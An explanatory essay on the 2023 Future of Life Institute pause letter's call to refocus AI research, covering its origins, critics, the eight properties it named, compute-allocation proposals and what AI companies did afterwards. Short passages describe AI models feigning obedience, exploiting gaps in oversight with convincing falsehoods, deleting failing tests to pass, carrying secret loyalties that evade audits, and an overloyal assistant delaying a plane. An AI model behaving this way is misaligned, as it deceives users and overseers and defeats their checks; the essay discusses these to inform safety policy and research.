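# The 2023 pause letter's call to refocus AI research on trustworthiness

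## What the letter asked for and where the idea came from

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that has worked on large-scale technological risks since 2014. It asked the laboratories that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems to stop, for at least six months, training anything more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that the American company OpenAI had released less than a month earlier. The pause made the headlines, but the letter also included a one-sentence request about what AI researchers should work on instead.

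The letter is dated 22 March 2023. Newspapers reported on it about a week later, when Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories. FLI's staff wrote the text and consulted the heads of several AI-focused NGOs, as well as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the Mila institute in Montreal, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

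False signatures appeared on the early list after someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president Xi Jinping among the fakes. FLI then tightened its checks. Its PDF copy of the letter, made on 5 May 2023, has 27,565 signatures, and the online version has since reached 31,810.

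Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed the letter. Critics quickly noticed that Musk's foundation had been FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. FLI's May list of prominent signatories includes three research scientists from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but no executives from DeepMind, OpenAI or their competitor Anthropic.

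### The sentence and its place in the argument

FLI argued that AI systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and that nobody should build more powerful ones without well-founded confidence that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. The larger the possible effects, the firmer that confidence had to be. FLI said that laboratories were racing each other and not doing the planning this required. It therefore called for a public and verifiable pause, with a government moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and independent experts would audit them. FLI did not want to halt AI development in general, only to step back from "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", meaning models whose inner workings nobody can read.

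The demand to refocus research comes directly after that limit, in its own paragraph. FLI wrote that research and development should turn to "today's powerful, state-of-the-art systems" and make them "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". Researchers would therefore keep working during the pause, but on existing systems and with a different aim. FLI also held out the prospect of a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy what it had already built.

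The refocusing demand applies to far more people than the pause. FLI expected the pause to affect only a very small group of developers, because so few could train a model more powerful than GPT-4. FLI's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the policy brief that followed the letter, reproduces an estimate that training GPT-4 took about eight times as much compute, or processing power, as the next-largest model and about seventy times as much as GPT-3. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI's FAQ suggested a threshold based on training compute. The refocusing demand has no threshold and applies to all AI research and development, whether at a university or at OpenAI.

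The call to refocus research is also the vaguest part of the letter. Elsewhere FLI asked laboratories to pause, governments to step in if they didn't, and developers to work with policymakers. The refocusing sentence is in the passive voice and doesn't name who should do the refocusing. FLI set no budget share or deadline, named no body to check progress, and didn't say how long the new aim should last. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), the announcement by Bengio's institute, Mila, treats improving existing systems as work for the six-month pause. FLI's wording allows that reading, but it equally allows a permanent change of course. Bengio warned at the press conference that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions. Anyone judging later whether research changed as FLI wanted can therefore check its direction but has no target to measure it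 against.

### What FLI asked governments to pay for

Three weeks later, FLI made a more specific proposal for public money. Its policy brief of 12 April 2023 has seven recommendations, and the sixth is to expand funding for technical AI safety research. This recommendation builds on a separate line of the letter, which asks governments for "robust public funding", but it also specifies a recipient and a number for part of the call to refocus research.

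FLI argued that private companies under-invest in safety. Private investors had put nearly $100 billion into AI in 2022, while about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on making AI safe and getting it to pursue what people intend (alignment). FLI added that companies with the most powerful models had recently shrunk or closed their "responsible AI" teams. Public research did not make up for this. The US National Science Foundation had set up AI institutes across many disciplines, but none worked specifically on the large-scale risks of powerful systems.

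The comparison is striking but loose, because it sets dollars against people and so gives no ratio. The figure of 100 came from TIME magazine. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) quotes the magazine's reporters as putting the number of researchers working on alignment alone at 80 to 120. FLI conceded in a footnote that its figure was probably a lower bound. It knew of a much higher count but distrusted it because it included everyone at any organisation that did some safety work, whatever their job.

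FLI wanted the new public money to go to three fields: alignment, "robustness and assurance," and explainability and interpretability. Robustness and assurance means making systems reliable in unexpected circumstances and letting their operators evaluate how well they perform. Explainability and interpretability research would help people see how an opaque model arrives at its output and judge whether to trust it. These fields cover perhaps half of the letter's eight adjectives. The brief proposes no separate research funding for accuracy, the first of the eight, and it discusses loyalty elsewhere, as a duty that law and industry standards should impose.

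FLI proposed only one specific figure, and it depended on governments creating national AI laboratories, which a former adviser to the British prime minister and a US taskforce had each called for. These laboratories would give academics access to computing power and data, and FLI proposed that at least 25% of the resources made available through them go to technical safety projects. For research funding in general, it asked only for "a significant increase". It proposed no share for companies' own research budgets, although companies did most of the work on the largest models. Instead, it relied on audits and legal liability to change what was profitable for them.

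### Earlier versions of the request

The idea had already appeared in FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter published that January, just after a conference in Puerto Rico. (FLI's website now dates it to October, but Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) announced it on 11 January.) FLI argued that the field had advanced far enough that researchers should look beyond "making AI more capable" and study how society could gain the most from it. In its view, researchers had until then mostly developed techniques without regard to their purpose. It stated the goal of the new work as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

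Within days of the earlier letter, Musk announced a $10 million donation for grants, administered by FLI, to fund the research the letter had called for, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The 2023 letter's call to refocus research had no such fund.

The 2015 signatories included the three co-founders of DeepMind, LeCun, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Ilya Sutskever, who would co-found OpenAI later that year. None of them is on FLI's list of prominent signatories for 2023. The difference in wording may explain some of this. In 2015 FLI asked for a second line of research alongside capability research (making systems able to do more), so signatories didn't have to give anything up. The 2023 letter's call to "refocus" research means taking effort away from other work. Even without the pause, a company racing its competitors will find that call much harder to agree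 to.

FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a set of 23 principles from a conference at Asilomar in California, came between the two letters. FLI surveyed the participants on each draft principle and kept those that at least 90% of them supported. The first principle is that research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". The second is that investment in AI should come with "funding for research on ensuring its beneficial use". Its examples include how to make systems robust enough that they don't malfunction or get hacked, and what values to align them with. These two principles already outline the pause letter's call to refocus research, since they set a research aim and give investors a duty to fund it, though they again don't specify an amount.

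The 2023 letter quotes a different principle, the twentieth, under which people should plan for and manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources". FLI complained that this was not happening, holding the field to a standard that many of its leading members had endorsed six years earlier.

### A third of the budget, and then a prohibition

In October 2023, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) supplied the missing number for companies. It called on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and the ethical use of AI. At least four of the 24 authors had signed FLI's letter: Bengio, Russell, Harari and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The revised version, published in *Science* in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, kept the one-third figure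 and included an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety.

This is a much firmer request than FLI's. It specifies who should act and what share they should spend, and outsiders could check compliance if companies published detailed enough accounts. The paper describes a third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, but a company could meet the demand and still spend twice as much on capabilities as on safety. Including "ethical use" also makes the category wider than technical safety research, so companies could count a good deal of other work toward the third.

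The paper proposed spending the money on problems chosen because some of them would probably persist even as AI systems became more capable. Systems behave unpredictably in new situations. More capable models get better at exploiting gaps in human oversight, for instance by producing false but convincing output. Developers discover dangerous abilities only during training, or well after release. Future systems might learn to feign obedience, a failure that researchers had then seen only in theoretical models. Problems that would go away as models improve have a weak claim on a safety budget, because ordinary commercial research will deal with them.

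The six months ran out without a pause, and FLI itself shifted its emphasis to law, as the title of its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) shows. FLI told its newsletter readers in September 2023 that the race between companies had only intensified. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is FLI's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies. Half a year later, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), a retrospective by FLI's executive director, still described the race as out of control and unregulated.

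In 2025 FLI published a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human abilities. It called for a prohibition on developing such systems until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed "safely and controllably". The statement has drawn 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. The 2023 letter called for safety research during a short pause, whereas the 2025 statement would prohibit development until that research has succeeded, however many years it takes.

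### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students writing for a course in spring 2023, emailed the 2023 pause letter's first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 of them interviews. When they signed, almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause, and several did not think it was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

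They signed anyway, mostly to get attention. Baeza-Yates saw that the famous names would give the letter public impact. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to notice. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a company that slows down alone risks falling behind the others.

The study is at best suggestive about the demand to refocus research. Struckman and Kupiec traced most of their respondents' worries to developers' inability to explain why their models behave as they do. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), recalled that in the early days it was exciting when a system did something unexpected in the laboratory. It was less exciting once the system was a product open to the world, and he wanted more research on explainable AI, which is close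 to what FLI asked for. But the students' questionnaire has items on the moratorium and none on redirecting research, so nobody knows how many people signed because of that demand. The sample is also small and, as Struckman and Kupiec admit, biased. Their figure of over 50,000 signatures is well above FLI's own counts and may include names that FLI had not yet checked.

### The quarrel over present harms

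The sharpest criticism came from people whose work FLI had cited. The first item in the letter's first footnote is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of ever-larger language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. FLI cited it as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks, but the four researchers did not accept that such intelligence existed. In a reply of 31 March 2023, they agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

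Their main criticism was that the letter neglected the harms AI was already causing. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, published these objections in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which calls the harms "real and present" and attributes them to what people and companies do with automated systems. It lists the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a huge scale, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few firms. It therefore argues that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was a privilege that some people did not have, and that the letter's priorities suited FLI's supporters.

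FLI replied in its FAQ, dated the same day. Asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms, it answered "Absolutely not" and said that work was needed on discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, damage to workers and environmental degradation. It pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. FLI wrote that the two sets of problems "are not mutually exclusive". Bengio and colleagues later took the same view, arguing that present and future risks often share causes and remedies.

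This is a fair defence against the charge of indifference, and the students' interviews support it, since many of the signatories they spoke to, including Vardi and Winfield, worried more about current problems than about catastrophe. It is a weaker answer about priorities, because attention and research money are limited even when two causes are compatible, and FLI did not say how to divide them.

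FLI's demand to refocus research is about today's systems, so the disagreement over it goes deeper than whether to focus on the present or the future. The demand's eight adjectives describe a model, but the four critics complained mostly about how companies behave. A robust, interpretable and well-aligned model can still depend on badly paid data labellers and on text that its developer took without asking, and research on the model would not change either practice.

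## The eight properties and their overlap with capability

FLI did not define any of its eight properties, so anyone checking whether research moved toward them must first decide what would count as progress. Governments and standards bodies had already defined most of them by 2023, though "loyal" had a much narrower source. "Accurate", and to some extent "robust" and "aligned", present a harder problem because companies already pay for this research to sell better products.

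### What each word means

An accurate system gives answers close to the true or accepted ones, and testers can score it on questions with known answers. A robust system maintains its performance when circumstances change, including in settings its developers did not expect. Testers can measure this by how far its score drops when someone rewords the questions or deliberately tries to make it fail. Both definitions follow those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as set out in *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework* by the law firm Metaverse Law. In the same framework, a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Testers could count how often a model gives usable help with making a weapon or does damage in a simulated job.

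A model is interpretable if people can work out from its internals why it produces its outputs. In one demanding test, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it. A system is transparent if people know that they are dealing with an AI, what it can and cannot do, and roughly what went into it. A checklist of published facts would measure transparency, though it would measure the developer more than the model.

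In FLI's policy brief, an aligned system learns and performs in line with people's intentions and values. One way to test this is to give the system a task where a shortcut earns the score but defeats the purpose. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug. A loyal system puts its user's interests first and avoids or discloses conflicts of interest, so a tester could make the same shopping request with and without a commission at stake and compare the answers. Trustworthiness is hardly a separate property, since a system earns trust by having the others. The closest thing to a test is to check whether people's confidence in a system matches how often it deserves that confidence.

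### Which words were standard

Apart from FLI's own Asilomar principles, the letter cites one earlier list, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. FLI cited it to support a different sentence, though, the one asking for protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The OECD wanted systems to function appropriately and not "pose unreasonable safety risk". This is a much weaker requirement, since a regulator can find a risk reasonable without being at all sure that it is absent. FLI called the recommendation "ample legal precedent", which overstates its legal weight.

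A group of 52 experts wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which calls for AI to be lawful, ethical and robust and divides this into seven requirements. CSER's announcement, *EU ethics guidelines published*, notes that Jaan Tallinn was one of the 52. Tallinn co-founded both FLI and CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. NIST published seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in January 2023, two months before the letter, in a framework excerpted as *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). FLI's FAQ lists that framework among the initiatives FLI had supported, so FLI knew this literature well.

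| FLI's word | OECD, 2019 | European Commission, 2019 | NIST, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| accurate | not named | part of technical robustness | part of "valid and reliable" |
| safe | yes | yes | yes |
| interpretable | as explainability | part of transparency | yes |
| transparent | yes | yes | yes |
| robust | yes | yes | part of "valid and reliable" |
| aligned | no (nearest: human-centred values) | no (nearest: human oversight) | no |
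| trustworthy | name for the whole list | name for the whole list | name for the whole list |
| loyal | no | no | no |

All three lists also include fairness, privacy and accountability, which FLI's sentence omits. Critics accused FLI of neglecting present harms, and this omission supports that charge better than most of the arguments they made at the time. FLI could answer that accountability is a matter for law, and the letter does ask for auditing and liability. But fairness and privacy are research problems with an established literature, and FLI could have added them to a list that already includes both "safe" and "trustworthy".

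"Aligned" was already a common word among AI safety researchers, but none of these three lists used it. The OECD moved somewhat closer to the idea in 2024, when it revised its principles to add that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that shows undesired behaviour.

### Loyal to whom?

*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) proposed the definition above. Anthony Aguirre is FLI's executive director and one of its co-founders, and Peter Reiner, one of his three co-authors, signed the letter.

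FLI did not cite the paper in the letter, so the link is an inference, but the policy brief makes it fairly safe. *AI Loyalty by Design* (Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up to the paper, says that systems should at minimum "transparently communicate unavoidable conflict-of-interest tradeoffs". In its brief, FLI asks that developers, "at a minimum", make "conflict-of-interest trade-offs" clear to users along with the output they affect.

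One of the brief's examples is an assistant that subtly favors a certain airline when booking flights because its developer profits. Suppose the partner airline charges $420, a rival flies the same route an hour later for $350, and the assistant recommends the $420 ticket as the most convenient. The assistant quotes the price accurately, books reliably, and puts nobody in danger. It also does what its developer intends, which is one common definition of alignment. But the user unknowingly pays $70 more than the rival's fare. A tester could expose the preference by swapping the airlines' names across many otherwise identical requests and checking whether the recommendation follows the name or the fare.

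FLI doubted that existing rules on labelling sponsored content would catch this, because it is hard to trace why a general-purpose model gave a particular answer. Besides disclosure, it wanted a legal duty to design systems that put users' interests first, as financial advisers and lawyers must already do for their clients. FLI proposed that an adviser who relies on AI should have to prove that the system meets the same standard, or be held responsible for any breach.

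Aguirre and colleagues had little faith in disclosure alone. They expected that companies would bury it in terms of use that nobody reads, or that users would dismiss it like a privacy notice. They preferred a different business model, such as a subscription, in which the company earns money from people's use of the assistant rather than from its recommendations.

In the Stanford policy brief *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) extend the argument to assistants that can spend their users' money. Someone who delegates a booking to an AI agent may never see the options it passed over, so a disclosure would do little to inform their choice. They would place a duty of loyalty on the companies that build and deploy agents in high-stakes consumer settings, since software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages. All this suggests that much of loyalty lies outside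 research, because a laboratory could solve every technical part of the problem while its sales department kept taking commissions.

Stuart Russell, whom FLI consulted on the letter, had pointed out that an assistant can also be too loyal. In Russell's example, as Aguirre and colleagues retell it, a user has accidentally promised the same evening to his wife, for their twentieth anniversary, and to a visiting secretary-general. The assistant solves the problem by getting the secretary-general's plane delayed. Russell's remedy is consequentialism, meaning that the assistant should weigh the results for everyone, not just its user.

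Aguirre and colleagues answer that true loyalty means adopting the user's own values and manners, and presumably few people would delay a planeload of passengers for a dinner. Developers would have to build this regard for others into simple assistants. More advanced ones could learn it from the user's decisions, subject to a minimum weight for other people's interests and some hard ethical limits. Aguirre and colleagues concede that unscrupulous users would still use their assistants for bad purposes. The answer works for decent users, but with the rest, only the minimum weight and the hard limits protect other people. Someone other than the user has to set these, so they are restrictions on loyalty.

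*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, treats hidden loyalty as a security threat. It covers models that advance the interests of a particular state, executive or other powerful actor without disclosing this to users, operators or auditors. It reports that developers can already train such loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download, in ways that escape black-box audits. These audits examine only a model's inputs and outputs. The paper also cites a frontier model, already in public use, that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Swapping the airlines' names is also a black-box audit, so a model with a well-hidden preference could pass it. Detecting that kind of disloyalty does need technical research, probably including interpretability.

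### Does the list pick out a different kind of research?

A call to refocus research makes sense only if the new research differs from the old. Making a model more accurate is capability research by any ordinary definition. A company could have spent the six months raising its model's exam scores and correctly claimed to be working on the first item in FLI's list. Alignment also overlaps with capability, since training a model to follow instructions brings it closer to what its users intend and makes it much easier to sell.

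Ren and colleagues tried to measure the overlap in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gathered dozens of language models' scores on standard capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between models. They used each model's value on that combination as its general capability score, then calculated how closely these scores correlated with results on each safety benchmark. A correlation near 1 means a model can do well on the "safety" benchmark largely by being more capable.

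Several well-known safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common falsehoods, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Benchmarks for social bias and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not. The correlation was negative on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because more capable models knew more. The result for calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, depended on the measure. The Brier score, which also rewards right answers, correlated strongly with capability, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated only weakly.

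Those models are long obsolete, but the leading models of autumn 2026 also differ widely in how they respond to questions they can't answer correctly. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer to such questions instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each failed on 40 questions out of 100, the first would give about 24 wrong answers and the second one or two.

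General capability is unlikely to explain a gap that wide among leading models. Developers can apparently make a model more honest about what it doesn't know without much changing how much it knows. But four models are too few to establish a correlation, and the firm ran them at different effort settings. A model could also get a perfect rate by declining every slightly hard question, so the rate means little without the number of right answers.

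FLI's list therefore mixes goals that competition already advances with goals that someone has to pursue deliberately. A funder following Bengio and colleagues' rule of favouring problems that will persist as models improve would spend little on increasing the number of right answers and a good deal on reducing guessing.

Correlations like those in *Safetywashing* show whether a property improves as models become more capable, but not whether research on that property makes models more capable. For example, more capable models may be no easier to interpret, but a company that learns to interpret its models may still find ways to train them better.

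### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Alignment research may also depend on advances in capability. Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that alignment research advances by trying methods on real systems and seeing what fails. Before large language models, researchers had little to test their ideas on and relied heavily on speculation. Belrose expected a pause to bring back those conditions, with plausible but false ideas becoming accepted because there was no new evidence to refute them. Researchers also can't observe some failures, such as feigned obedience, until models are capable enough to show them.

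This argument is strong against a long pause but weak against a six-month one, because researchers could have kept studying GPT-4 and were far from learning all they could from it. A more practical obstacle was that OpenAI did not share the model's internals, so outsiders could not do interpretability work on it with or without a pause. People can also support slowing down without neglecting safety research. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, favours significant effort on restraint but rejects the view that the field should effectively give up on technical progress and campaign for restraint instead.

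Time matters as well as access. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from capability research to safety research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes the world to the risks of each capability level for longer. Taking the compute from customers instead does not change when new capabilities arrive.

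In Gan's baseline, diverting customers' compute to safety early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting assumption. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. These figures are not forecasts, because the starting probabilities are assumptions, but they cast doubt on the idea, implicit in "refocused", that more safety research requires less capability research. Gan also finds that committing compute before anyone knows what the safety technology will be has little downside, unless the safety work itself advances capability.

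### Drawing the line by compute

A regulator would need a rule for telling the two kinds of work apart. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose one based on the work's effects, not its purpose. Compute counts as "capabilities" compute if it improves capabilities at all, even when the same work also improves safety. This includes experiments to improve algorithms or data, the training of more capable models, and any in-house use of AI that supports such work. They admit that they have no crisp definition, but think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute it reports as something else.

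Under this rule, research on accuracy would count as capability research, and so would much of the work on robustness and alignment. FLI asked companies to do more of several things that Dean and Larsen would have them limit.

Under their plan, companies would log every computing job, sort the jobs using both AI and human judgement, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In their example, an imaginary company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers rather than to safety research. The customer share rises from 19% to 51%, while research with minimal effects on capability rises from 4% to 11%. In the version on their group's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development,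 by a year.

A company could cheat by labelling capability work as safety work, or by running it on computers that aren't counted. Dean and Larsen warn that both can happen without explicit deception, presumably because staff have good reason to settle doubtful cases in their employer's favour. Serving customers can also contribute to capability work, since a company can train new models on its users' conversations, so the plan counts that portion separately. As a check, companies would describe about 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any limit on AI research needs this kind of audit, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors.

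Dean and Larsen think their basic procedure would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is larger than the amount their imaginary company uses for non-capability research before the cuts.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as harmless. They would consider dropping the exemption for narrow safety work if auditors found the boundary too hard to judge. A cap on capability research would then also restrict research that FLI wanted more of. Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. This keeps an audit manageable, but it would miss a researcher who discovers a better training method in a few small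 experiments and labels them as safety work.

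## What the AI companies did afterwards

When FLI published its letter, several large technology companies were cutting the staff who worked on responsible AI. Platformer reported on 13 March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its whole ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in 2022. Microsoft kept the separate office that wrote its AI rules but lost the people who helped product designers apply them. Two weeks after Platformer's report, the Financial Times reported similar cuts at Meta, Google, Amazon and Twitter.

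These cuts are hard to use as a baseline for measuring whether companies refocused their research as the letter asked, because many of the lost jobs concerned fairness and the social effects of products, which the eight qualities FLI listed mostly don't cover. A company could close such a team and still hire more alignment researchers.

### The first replies

OpenAI did not answer the letter directly at first. On 5 April 2023 it published *Our approach to AI safety*, in which it said it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it. This was the kind of work FLI wanted, but OpenAI had done it before the letter, to prepare for a product launch.

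Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded at an MIT event on 13 April. He agreed that companies should move cautiously and be more rigorous about safety, but said the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have kept to part of the pause for a few months without agreeing to it. He also said OpenAI was building things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had ignored. This is a fair criticism of the pause, which applied only to training larger models, but the letter's call to refocus research was about existing systems and did cover such issues. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thought the concerns deserved discussion but saw no way to arrange a pause without governments.

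No frontier company announced a pause. In its newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that the AI race had only intensified. FLI credited the letter with starting a public conversation about existential risk but did not claim that companies had redirected their research.

### OpenAI's promised 20%

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI made a much more specific promise than any in its first reply. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that would try within four years to solve the alignment of AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

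The words "to date" limited this promise a good deal. If OpenAI had 100 chips in July 2023 and reserved 20 of them for the team, those 20 would be only 2% of the total once the company had 1,000. Even so, OpenAI was offering a fixed part of its existing computing power, which its other researchers were competing for. That was probably the closest any company came to accepting the letter's call to refocus research.

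Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team's compute allocation never came near the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Fortune's sources were about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the matter, but Leike, who resigned that month, said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved the remaining members into other research groups.

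In September 2024 OpenAI created a smaller team called Mission Alignment, led by Joshua Achiam. Despite its name, the team mainly helped staff and the public understand the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team, reassigned its six or seven members and made Achiam "chief futurist". The closure is weak evidence about OpenAI's safety research, since the team did little of it. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team is stronger evidence, because the company had promised that team a specific amount of computing power and apparently failed to deliver it.

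### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, made safety work a condition of building stronger models rather than setting aside a share of resources for it. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Sarah Myers West summarises the pledge in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*: if Anthropic believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

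This promise could have forced the company to refocus when it mattered most. A company that can't train its next model until it has solved a safety problem has a strong commercial reason to put its best people on that problem, but only as long as it expects to keep its promise.

Anthropic withdrew the unconditional promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. TIME reported that the company would consider a delay only if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors continued. The argument has some force, since a less careful rival could overtake a company that paused, but Anthropic already knew about its competitors when it made the promise in 2023.

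According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors do.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

In an August 2024 summary of their work, Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, which means it had nearly doubled in under two years. This growth doesn't show a change in priorities, because Google had merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023 and was also hiring for capability research.

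Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, was preparing to compete with OpenAI when he signed it. He registered X.AI Corp in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter's date, and launched xAI publicly in July. At the launch, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this seemed unrealistic, so xAI would build it. Three years later, the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. Of the companies covered here, xAI seems to have done the least of what the letter asked.

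### How much of the research is safety research?

Anthropic has published the most direct measurement. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, describes how the company tracks its use of compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The total excludes the compute used to serve customers, so safety work would be a smaller share of all Anthropic's compute.

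Anthropic chose to track compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An auditor can check what a chip was doing more easily than what a researcher was thinking about. But compute probably understates safety effort, because much of this work depends more on people than on chips. A safety researcher may spend weeks reading a model's transcripts or examining a small model, while one large training run occupies thousands of chips. If a quarter of a company's researchers worked on safety and each of the others used five times as much compute as each safety researcher, safety would take about 6% of the research compute.

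The figure has other weaknesses. It covers only one week, so a large training run that week would lower it. Anthropic also decided for itself what counted as safety work, and the line between safety and capability research is open to interpretation.

Even with generous allowances, 6% is far below the one-third of R&D budgets that Bengio and colleagues proposed. If compute made up half of Anthropic's research budget, the company would have to spend about 60% of the other half, which is largely salaries, on safety to reach a third overall. There is no comparable figure for 2023, so the estimate can't show whether the share has changed since then.

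*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publications index, which begins in 2023. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else, and a regression estimated how safety's share changed over time at each company. The share rose at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, and fell clearly at Anthropic.

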